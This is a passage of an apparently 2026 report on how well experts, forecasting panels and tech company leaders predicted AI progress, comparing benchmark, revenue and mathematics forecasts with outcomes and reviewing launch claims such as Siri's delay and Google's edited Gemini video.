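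In 2023 the respondents expected most of the 39 tasks to be feasible for AI within ten years. They thought that wiring a new house was 17 years away, researching and writing a good machine learning paper 19 years, and proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals 22 years. The most distant task, at 27 years, was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

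### Unsolved problems in mathematics

A 2023 forecast of 27 years implied a date of about 2050, but after another year of progress, the median answer in December 2024 was about 2054. The later date may reflect a change of method, because AI Impacts had planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds.

AI began solving such problems about seventeen months after the December 2024 survey. In mid-May 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post, 2026). The Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was resolved in September. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft policy paper for Dutch mathematics, lists both among the long-standing problems that people resolved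 in 2026 with substantial help from AI.

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to a large set of open problems. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by that month. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, collected mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that a technique from his work, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, appeared in solutions to two quite unrelated problems.

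According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November using the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Counting from September 2026, the median forecast was 28 years too late. The error is slightly larger by the survey's own definition, because if a laboratory solved the problem in September 2026, the task was arguably feasible by September 2025, nine months after the researchers gave their answers. People worked alongside the models on some of these proofs, so one could argue that the milestone has not yet been reached. If it were reached in 2030, the median would still be 24 years too late.

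Even Todd, who generally expected faster progress than other forecasters, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had assumed that finding something new would be much harder than answering difficult questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

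Other groups expected an earlier date than the researchers in the survey, or at least disagreed more openly. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Those conditions are stricter than the survey's, yet the median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts on a 2025 panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

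### Non-response, effort and vague milestones

About 85% of the people Grace's team invited to its 2023 survey did not take part. A reader of Grace's (2024) summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's dangers might have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

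The best-documented response bias has only a small effect on the forecast dates. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the usual rate, and the date by which they expected machines to outperform humans at every task was 11 years earlier than the date other respondents gave. If they were 40% of those invited, they would be about 34% of respondents, and correcting for this would make the average date less than a year earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a different concern, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That would make the dates too early, but the dates for mathematics and language were much too late.

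Respondents received about $50 regardless of their answers and spent about 15 minutes on the survey. Few had reason to check whether a program had already won at poker. Rewards for accuracy might have prompted more care, but the paid forecasters in the Hypermind contest also greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. Researchers can't track most individuals across survey rounds to learn whose judgement is good, because only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

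Vague milestones make the scores uncertain. One such milestone was to beat the best human players of the strategy game StarCraft II. An AI system had beaten professionals, but it lost some games to the leading player, Serral, even when he played under heavy restrictions. Rethink Priorities first ruled that AI had met this milestone and then reversed the decision. That change and one other ruling raised the researchers' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21, which removed a third of their lead over someone who always says 50%. Alexander counted the history essay as a success, but Rethink Priorities did not. Alexander also marked transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as achieved in his table for the 2016 forecasts but as not achieved in his table for the 2022 forecasts.

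Both checks date from 2023, and many more forecasts have since come due. When Alexander wrote, AI had reached six of the 15 milestones that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected in 2026. The remaining milestones included assembling any Lego set and outrunning the best humans over five kilometres. The forecasts of human-level AI will take longer to test. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a single outcome can hardly show whether that probability was right.

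## Repeated panels and published scorecards, 2025 and 2026

Grace's team could rarely compare one researcher's answers across rounds, and people could argue about whether AI had reached some of the milestones. Two newer exercises collect forecasts of measured quantities such as benchmark scores and company revenue, and one of them surveys the same people every month or so. Some forecasters who expected very fast progress have also graded their own predictions in public. These records let us compare people who expected a lot from AI with people who expected less.

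### Who made the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including heavily cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts explained their answers in writing and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as Grace's respondents spent on theirs.

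On most numerical questions, each panellist gives a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Experts disagreed a lot, which the institute's "median expert" figures don't show. Differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and experts' uncertainty about their own answers for the other 49%. An expert's field made little difference.

The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed were recruited by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. They made their forecasts for 2025 around the start of that year. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Nine in ten expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2040. The experts on LEAP expect much slower progress. In spring 2026 they were asked when most of the panel would agree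 that AI could do nearly all non-physical work better than most professionals. Their median answer, assuming it happens this century, was 2050.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

The AI Digest respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open, and it raised three of the starting scores:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
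|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered after the o3 announcement. By then, more than half of the increase they were asked to forecast had already happened.

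Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, recorded her answers about a week before the announcement. She reports in her review on Planned Obsolescence that she predicted faster progress than occurred on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

The misses on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified look more alike in log-odds than in percentage points. AI gained about 1.9 times as much as the median respondent expected on Cybench, and about half as much as expected on SWE-bench Verified, counting from o3's 71.7%. Faulty problems probably don't explain the SWE-bench Verified shortfall, because the models Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have together solved 87% of its problems.

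Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were about as accurate. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a research group known for predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon, came 10th, 16th and 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench. Their worst results relative to other entrants came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. The group named only staff who agreed to be named, so these ranks may overstate how well its staff did as a whole.

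### FrontierMath after 2025

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, panellists also forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of that year. They were forecasting only about half as far ahead as the AI Digest respondents, but they did worse. The median expert forecast 31% and the median member of the public 27%.

Much of the difference seems to come from the starting score. The panel saw 19%, from Epoch AI's own test of OpenAI's o4-mini, while most AI Digest respondents had seen the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3. The panel's experts expected a gain of 0.65 in log-odds, and the AI Digest median implies a gain of 0.75 from o3's score. The two groups therefore expected fairly similar gains from their respective starting points.

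The outcome for 2025 was at least within the typical expert's range. The median upper value was 41%, just above the result. The later forecasts failed badly:

| End of | Median expert | Typical expert's middle range | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 50% |

The best score reached 94% in September 2026. The typical expert had thought there was about a one-in-four chance of passing 93% by the end of 2030. The median expert had expected the score to rise from 19% by about 2.5 in log-odds over more than five years, but it rose by 4.2 in seventeen months. The ratio between those gains is rough because a few extra problems change the log-odds a lot near the ceiling, but the forecast for 2030 was too low on any scale. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts to the experts.

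Todd, who sits on the panel, describes his 32% as a forecast for the end of 2026, but Murphy and colleagues list no 2026 date for this question. The figure would also be low for 2026, because interpolating between the experts' medians gives a number in the low forties, and Todd writes that he was more optimistic than most. It fits much better as a forecast for the end of 2025, one point above the expert median. He would then have been about 9 points too low, not 62. His forecast for 2030 was 97%, which AI had almost reached by September 2026.

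Cotra concluded that she had overestimated benchmark progress in 2025. In her next forecast, she estimated that FrontierMath would reach about 80% by the end of 2026. By September, the score was already 14 points higher.

### Competition programming

LEAP's fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, covered LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of problems from programming contests. Its makers keep adding new problems, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the forecast for 2030.

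A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and a forecast of 14% meant about two. Five successes in 15 are consistent with a true success rate of about 15 to 58%, so the score is only a rough measure of ability. But the forecasting question depends on the best recorded score, and the institute says it will resolve at 33% or higher.

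Todd gives a different figure for the end of 2025, 53%, without naming the set of problems. That would be eight solved on a set of 15, so he may be reporting a later or better run on the same problems. The figure may also come from another quarter's set or from problems below the hard level. When the benchmark first appeared, the best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. GPT-5.2's 33% is therefore safer to compare with the panel's forecast. Todd himself forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but both figures for the end of 2025 already exceed his forecast.

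### Time horizons

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of 2026. The longest on record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months.

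On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts. Todd says AI reached three hours in April, presumably because he counts from the model's release. If so, the 1.5-hour figure the panel saw was out of date almost as soon as the survey opened. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought that was on track.

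Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this question. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### Revenue, use and public concern

Forecasters consistently underestimated the revenue of AI companies, even those who had overestimated benchmark scores. The figures below are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve:

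| Forecaster | Companies and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents (median) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Ajeya Cotra | The same | $17 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
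| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Part of the AI Digest respondents' error came from the survey, which gave the three companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times. Growth at that rate from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly 40% of the gap. The rest is forecasting error, because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

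Cotra first suspected that she had confused annualised revenue with the year's total, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised that she had multiplied the survey's starting figure. In her review she says her errors were the opposite of the ones people are usually thought to make, which are underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating practical usefulness. For December 2026 she forecasts $110 billion for the same three companies. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at that date is $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high.

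Forecasts of how much people would use AI also depended on the starting figure. LEAP gave its panellists an estimate that AI assisted 2% of American working hours in November 2024. The economists who made the estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. According to Todd, most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025 and the actual figure was 5.7%. If he is describing the same measure, forecasters underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, since they expected it to double and it grew by about 40% from the revised midpoint.

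Businesses have also misjudged their own use of AI. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to. According to *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covering 2023 to 2026, firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently their forecasts have been close.

The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%, up from about 0.45% a year earlier.

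Respondents did no better than chance at forecasting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models might be. The median respondent gave probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity, for models acting autonomously, and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The resulting Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, although three related questions are a very small test.

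### The pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes far more capable than humans during 2027. The scenario includes many numerical predictions, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked those for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo had both worked on the scenario, so they were grading their own predictions.

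They expressed each result as a pace, with 1 meaning that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 meaning that it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, taking about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

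Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall estimate was that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised it to about 75% on newer data. The estimate depends on how one weighs the predictions. Grouping them into categories and averaging the categories gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was 84%, but they considered those figures less informative.

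Progress on SWE-bench Verified, which the AI Digest respondents also overestimated, was much slower than in the scenario, where the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario.

The result for METR's time horizon depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress ran at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' forecasting model.

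Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. One was that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025 but struggle to attract users. They think this came true with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released that July. The scenario also described such agents as impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. People who expected extremely fast progress had therefore allowed for disappointing products.

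At 65% of the scenario's pace, its leap from automated programming to superhuman AI would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Todd points out that the scenario was its authors' mode, the outcome they thought most likely, and that their median was later. They should therefore have expected progress slower than the scenario more often than not. Progress at three-quarters of the scenario's pace was still fast enough for Todd to count *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he checked.

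### Scoring forecasts before they are due

Todd's scorecard, published on 24 October 2026, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the past eighteen months of progress the most, that AI experts did better but still predicted too little, and that company leaders mostly predicted slightly too much. Todd also underestimated progress. In March 2025 he had roughly projected existing trends to the end of 2026, and he counts about three of those figures as on track and three or four as too low. Three of his five later, formal forecasts had outcomes within his stated range, while the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

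Many of the forecasts Todd checked run to the end of 2026 or beyond, and scoring them early makes it easier to find forecasts that were too low than too high. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast that AI has already passed is certain to be too low, while one that is too high can't be confirmed as such until its deadline. The clearest overestimates in these records, on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, come from the AI Digest survey and the grading of *AI 2027*, which covered predictions that had come due. Todd's scorecard therefore probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors were. Early scoring doesn't explain the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI reached the experts' forecasts for 2030 by 2026 or earlier.

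Some panellists have raised their estimates of AI's importance. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

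## Dated predictions by company leaders

Todd judged company leaders "only a little" too optimistic and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that events they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Leaders seldom state probabilities, so testing the rule means working out the deadline from their exact words and checking how long the event took to happen.

### Amodei on AI-written code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations about a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure.

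The latest deadline for Amodei's 90% prediction was 10 September 2025. He qualified his twelve-month prediction with "may", but news coverage soon dropped the word. A photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) described him as predicting, without qualification, that AI would write all code by the following year.

He didn't say whose code he meant, and whether he was right depends on that. Across the industry, he was far off. Just after the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but a survey by the software company Sonar supports the same conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*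 (2026), the survey's 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

Anthropic came closer. In October 2025 Amodei told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true", then narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote closer to half of the merged code (code accepted into the main codebase) across the company. It forecast that Anthropic would reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, about nine to fifteen months after the prediction.

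That estimate was about right, or slightly early. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, put the share of code written by AI across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", Fortune (2026) reported. A later, more careful count in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was lower, with Claude writing more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and Google reported 75% that month.

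Industry-wide figures were still around half that autumn, eighteen months after Amodei spoke, and well short of 90%. A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found that AI generated 47% of new code (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). On GitHub, AI agents started over 40% of September's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The two figures measure different things, and neither covers all code.

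Even a correct figure would be a poor measure of how much work AI had taken over, because a high AI share can come mostly from extra code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, people still wrote the other 20%, or about 1.6 times as much code as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from the eightfold rise that each researcher's effective output had at least doubled, though some colleagues disagreed. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

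These differences explain why people who checked the same sentence reached different verdicts. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* marks it "False in the relevant sense", arguing that lines of code are the wrong measure. *Claim Chowder* (2026), published on the technology blog Daring Fireball a year after the speech, concluded that Amodei's only mistake was putting it too simply.

In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own coding agents. His prediction is easier to score because it specifies a project, a threshold and a deadline of October 2026, so Meta could settle it by reporting what share of that code AI writes. Amodei made a more ambitious prediction in January 2026, when he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which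 gives him until January 2027.

### Altman on agents in the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year, and that they might materially change what companies produced. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) lists this among the year's boldest predictions, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed.

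The wording of Altman's prediction makes it hard to judge firmly. "May" allows for nothing happening, and a few agents at a few firms would count as "the first." By autumn 2025, programmers at Anthropic were giving Claude a large share of their coding, so Altman was right on a narrow reading. But OpenAI's own ChatGPT agent struggled to attract users, and anyone who took "the workforce" to mean workers in general would call the prediction wrong.

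The claim about company output has better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised programmers' productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output or employment. Code review became the bottleneck, as reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

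### Musk on self-driving cars

Elon Musk has been setting dates for self-driving Teslas since 2015, and in most years the date was that year or the next. These are some of the best-known:

| When he spoke | What he predicted | Deadline | What Tesla had by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 | Driver assistance that needed constant supervision |
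| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such trip |
| April 2019 | Robotaxis "next year" | End of 2020 | A supervised trial of city driving with a few customers |
| January 2022 | Self-driving safer than a human driver | End of 2022 | City driving that owners still had to supervise |
| January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with an employee in each car |
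| July 2025 | Robotaxis within reach of half the US population | End of 2025 | Services in Austin and the San Francisco area, with staff in the cars |

In January 2026 Tesla began running a few of its Austin taxis with no employee inside. The software it sold to car owners was still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements made since 1950, including two by Zimmer and six by Musk.

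### Musk on AI smarter than any human

Musk's dates for superhuman AI have moved in the same way, with his latest date slipping by about a year each year. In 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Gizmodo reported that he again gave the end of 2025 late that year. During 2025 he said it might happen that year and, if not, "next year for sure". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave the end of 2027 as the latest date.

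*2025 in AI predictions* judges Musk's 2025 date "mostly false", and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. Evaluating it became harder in 2026, when AI systems proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Someone judging by mathematics alone could say that Musk was only about a year early. His own definition was "smarter than any human at anything". If "anything" means any one activity, chess programs met that definition decades ago. If it means every activity, AI had not met it by autumn 2026, when people still led about three-quarters of the research at one of the companies most eager to hand it over to AI.

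### Predictions that came true on time or early

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought AI systems would probably become "world-class mathematicians" within a year. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, two months before his deadline. Results that autumn left little doubt that AI had reached that standard, though the one disproof may not have been enough to show it. Schmidt had expected AI programmers of the same standard within one to two years.

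OpenAI underestimated its own systems. In November 2025 it forecast that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and it was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028. The Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 showed that "very small" was too low. The result doesn't contradict the 2028 forecast, which gave a date by which the company felt confident of significant discoveries and didn't rule out earlier ones.

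### Testing the six-to-eighteen-month rule

If Todd's rule holds, the actual wait divided by the wait the leader stated should be between 1 and 3. A ratio below 1 means the event came early.

| Prediction | Stated wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code, at Anthropic | 6 months | About 10 months by Cherny's account, probably over 14 by the company's count | 1.7, or over 2.3 |
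| AI writes 90% of code, across the industry | 6 months | Over 18 months | Over 3 |
| Complete autonomy (Musk, 2015) | 24 months | At least 121 months | At least 5 |
| Robotaxis (Musk, 2019) | 20 months | 81 months | 4 |
| Unsupervised rides in Austin (Musk, 2025) | 5 months | 12 months | 2.4 |
| AI mathematicians (Schmidt) | 12 months | 10 months | 0.8 |

The self-driving figures favor Musk because they count a few cars in one city as success. Even so, the rule fails badly for his early promises and would have misled anyone who used it to plan around them. Stretching two years to six would have put driverless Teslas on the road by the end of 2021. The rule works for his promise about Austin, which he made when the service was nearly ready. It also works for Amodei's prediction if he meant Anthropic, but not if he meant everybody.

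Todd's rule summarises eighteen months of mostly software predictions, during which AI improved faster than most people expected, so it probably doesn't carry over to leaders' promises in general. Promises are also harder to keep when they rule out human supervision. A company can count code as AI-written while an engineer still checks it, but a car is driverless only when nobody in it has to watch the road. Tesla could offer supervised driving years before it could offer driving without a supervisor.

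The rule is also lenient with longer deadlines. Tripling the wait extends a one-year prediction made in January 2025 to January 2028, so Altman's prediction about agents can't fail the test yet. Adding a year fits "six to 18" equally well and would move his deadline to the end of 2026.

### Memorable, vague and self-fulfilling predictions

A list of famous predictions can't show how often leaders are right. AI Forecast Ledger is meant to log the "loudest" ones, and by September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven. Of those five, the three by company leaders had all missed, and only a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Olympiad gold medal had come true. But a hit-or-miss grade treats Amodei's delay of some months at Anthropic the same as Musk's delay of eight years. Keenable selected its statements because they had missed their deadlines, so its long run of failures was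 guaranteed. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated AI, but warned of a selection effect, since people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. A reader suggested collecting every prediction by the hundred most prominent commentators and scoring them automatically, which would remove much of the problem.

Many statements can't be scored at all. Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon", which sets no date by which the prediction could fail. When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested about two and a half years for companies of two or three people, Altman thought it could happen sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a similar but harder question with specific thresholds, which was when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would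 each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave even odds by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027, so the forecast can be scored on those dates.

Leaders can also make their own predictions come true, or come close enough to claim success. Tesla kept its June 2025 date in Austin by putting an employee in each car. Anthropic could raise the share of code that Claude writes by having it produce more tests and one-off tools, without Claude replacing much of anyone's work. OpenAI's models did some of the mathematics that made the company's own forecast look too cautious. When a leader's date proves accurate, the reason may therefore be good judgement about AI or the company's efforts to meet that date.

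## Launch claims compared with the products that shipped

Companies can test a product before advertising it, but launch claims were still wrong in several ways. Apple advertised phones with a feature that arrived more than a year late, and Google edited a demonstration. Other firms sold tools that worked only occasionally, or quoted accuracy figures from tests that favored their products. In a few cases the product did more than its maker had claimed.

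### Late delivery: Siri

Apple promised the personalised Siri within 12 months of June 2024 but took 27 months. That is about 2.3 times the stated wait, within the range of 1 to 3 times that Todd's rule gives for company leaders, so the forecast missed by an ordinary amount.

Apple showed the new Siri in advertisements and videos for the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024. It withdrew them only when it postponed the features in March 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* describes the federal suit that followed in San Jose, California, and cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it. If that is right, the advertisements were false when they ran, even if Apple hoped to finish the features later. Apple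 settled before any court decided the question.

Apple did release other parts of the package, which it calls Apple Intelligence. Engadget's *Apple will pay $250 million for failing to deliver its AI-powered Siri* reports that text editing, image generation and a link to ChatGPT came out in stages during 2024 and 2025. But customers did not get an assistant that understood what was on their phone and could act in their apps. Apple delayed it more than once. The software developer Michael Tsai's blog post *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) lists a further delay in February 2026, by which time Apple was building the features on Google's Gemini models.

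The settlement offers American buyers of the iPhone 16 range and the iPhone 15 Pro up to $95 back (Gioino, 2026, *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver*). Tsai expects something closer to $25, which he thinks is poor consolation for someone who bought an $800 phone because of the advertisements. A judge has given preliminary approval and set the final hearing for 24 February 2027 (MacRumors, 2026). Claims close on 21 December 2026, according to CBS News' *Apple settlement offers eligible iPhone owners up to $95*. Apple agreed to the $250 million to end a lawsuit, so the sum doesn't measure how far Siri fell short. Apple released none of the advertised feature until September 2026.

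### Staged demonstration: Gemini

Google announced Gemini, its family of models for text, images and sound, on 6 December 2023. It also released a six-minute video in which a person draws a duck, shuffles cups and makes hand gestures while Gemini seems to watch and answer aloud in real time, but this conversation never took place. Google had filmed the hands, then given Gemini still frames from the footage with typed questions, as it confirmed to Bloomberg the next day.

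The typed questions also gave more help than the spoken ones. In the video, the person makes three gestures one after another and Gemini works out that the game is rock, paper, scissors. In the version Google posted for software developers, the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they showed a game. Google disclosed in a note under the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but didn't mention the still pictures or the typing. Google said in its defence that the answers were real and that the video showed what developers might one day build.

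Google claimed no success rate, so this gap can't be measured in percentage points. Gemini could recognise the game from three photographs and a hint. The evidence did not show that it could follow live video, hold a spoken conversation about it, or recognise the game unprompted. In May 2024, Google showed a prototype assistant that talked about what a phone's camera saw, and said it had filmed the demonstration in real time. Phone users got a similar feature in the spring of 2025, about sixteen months after the edited video. The edited video was early if taken as a preview, but it misled viewers who took it for a recording.

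### A feature that works some of the time: Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and then writes, runs and corrects code by itself. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, called it a "tireless, skilled teammate". Cognition had also tried Devin on paid jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Wu wrote that "it could do those too!"

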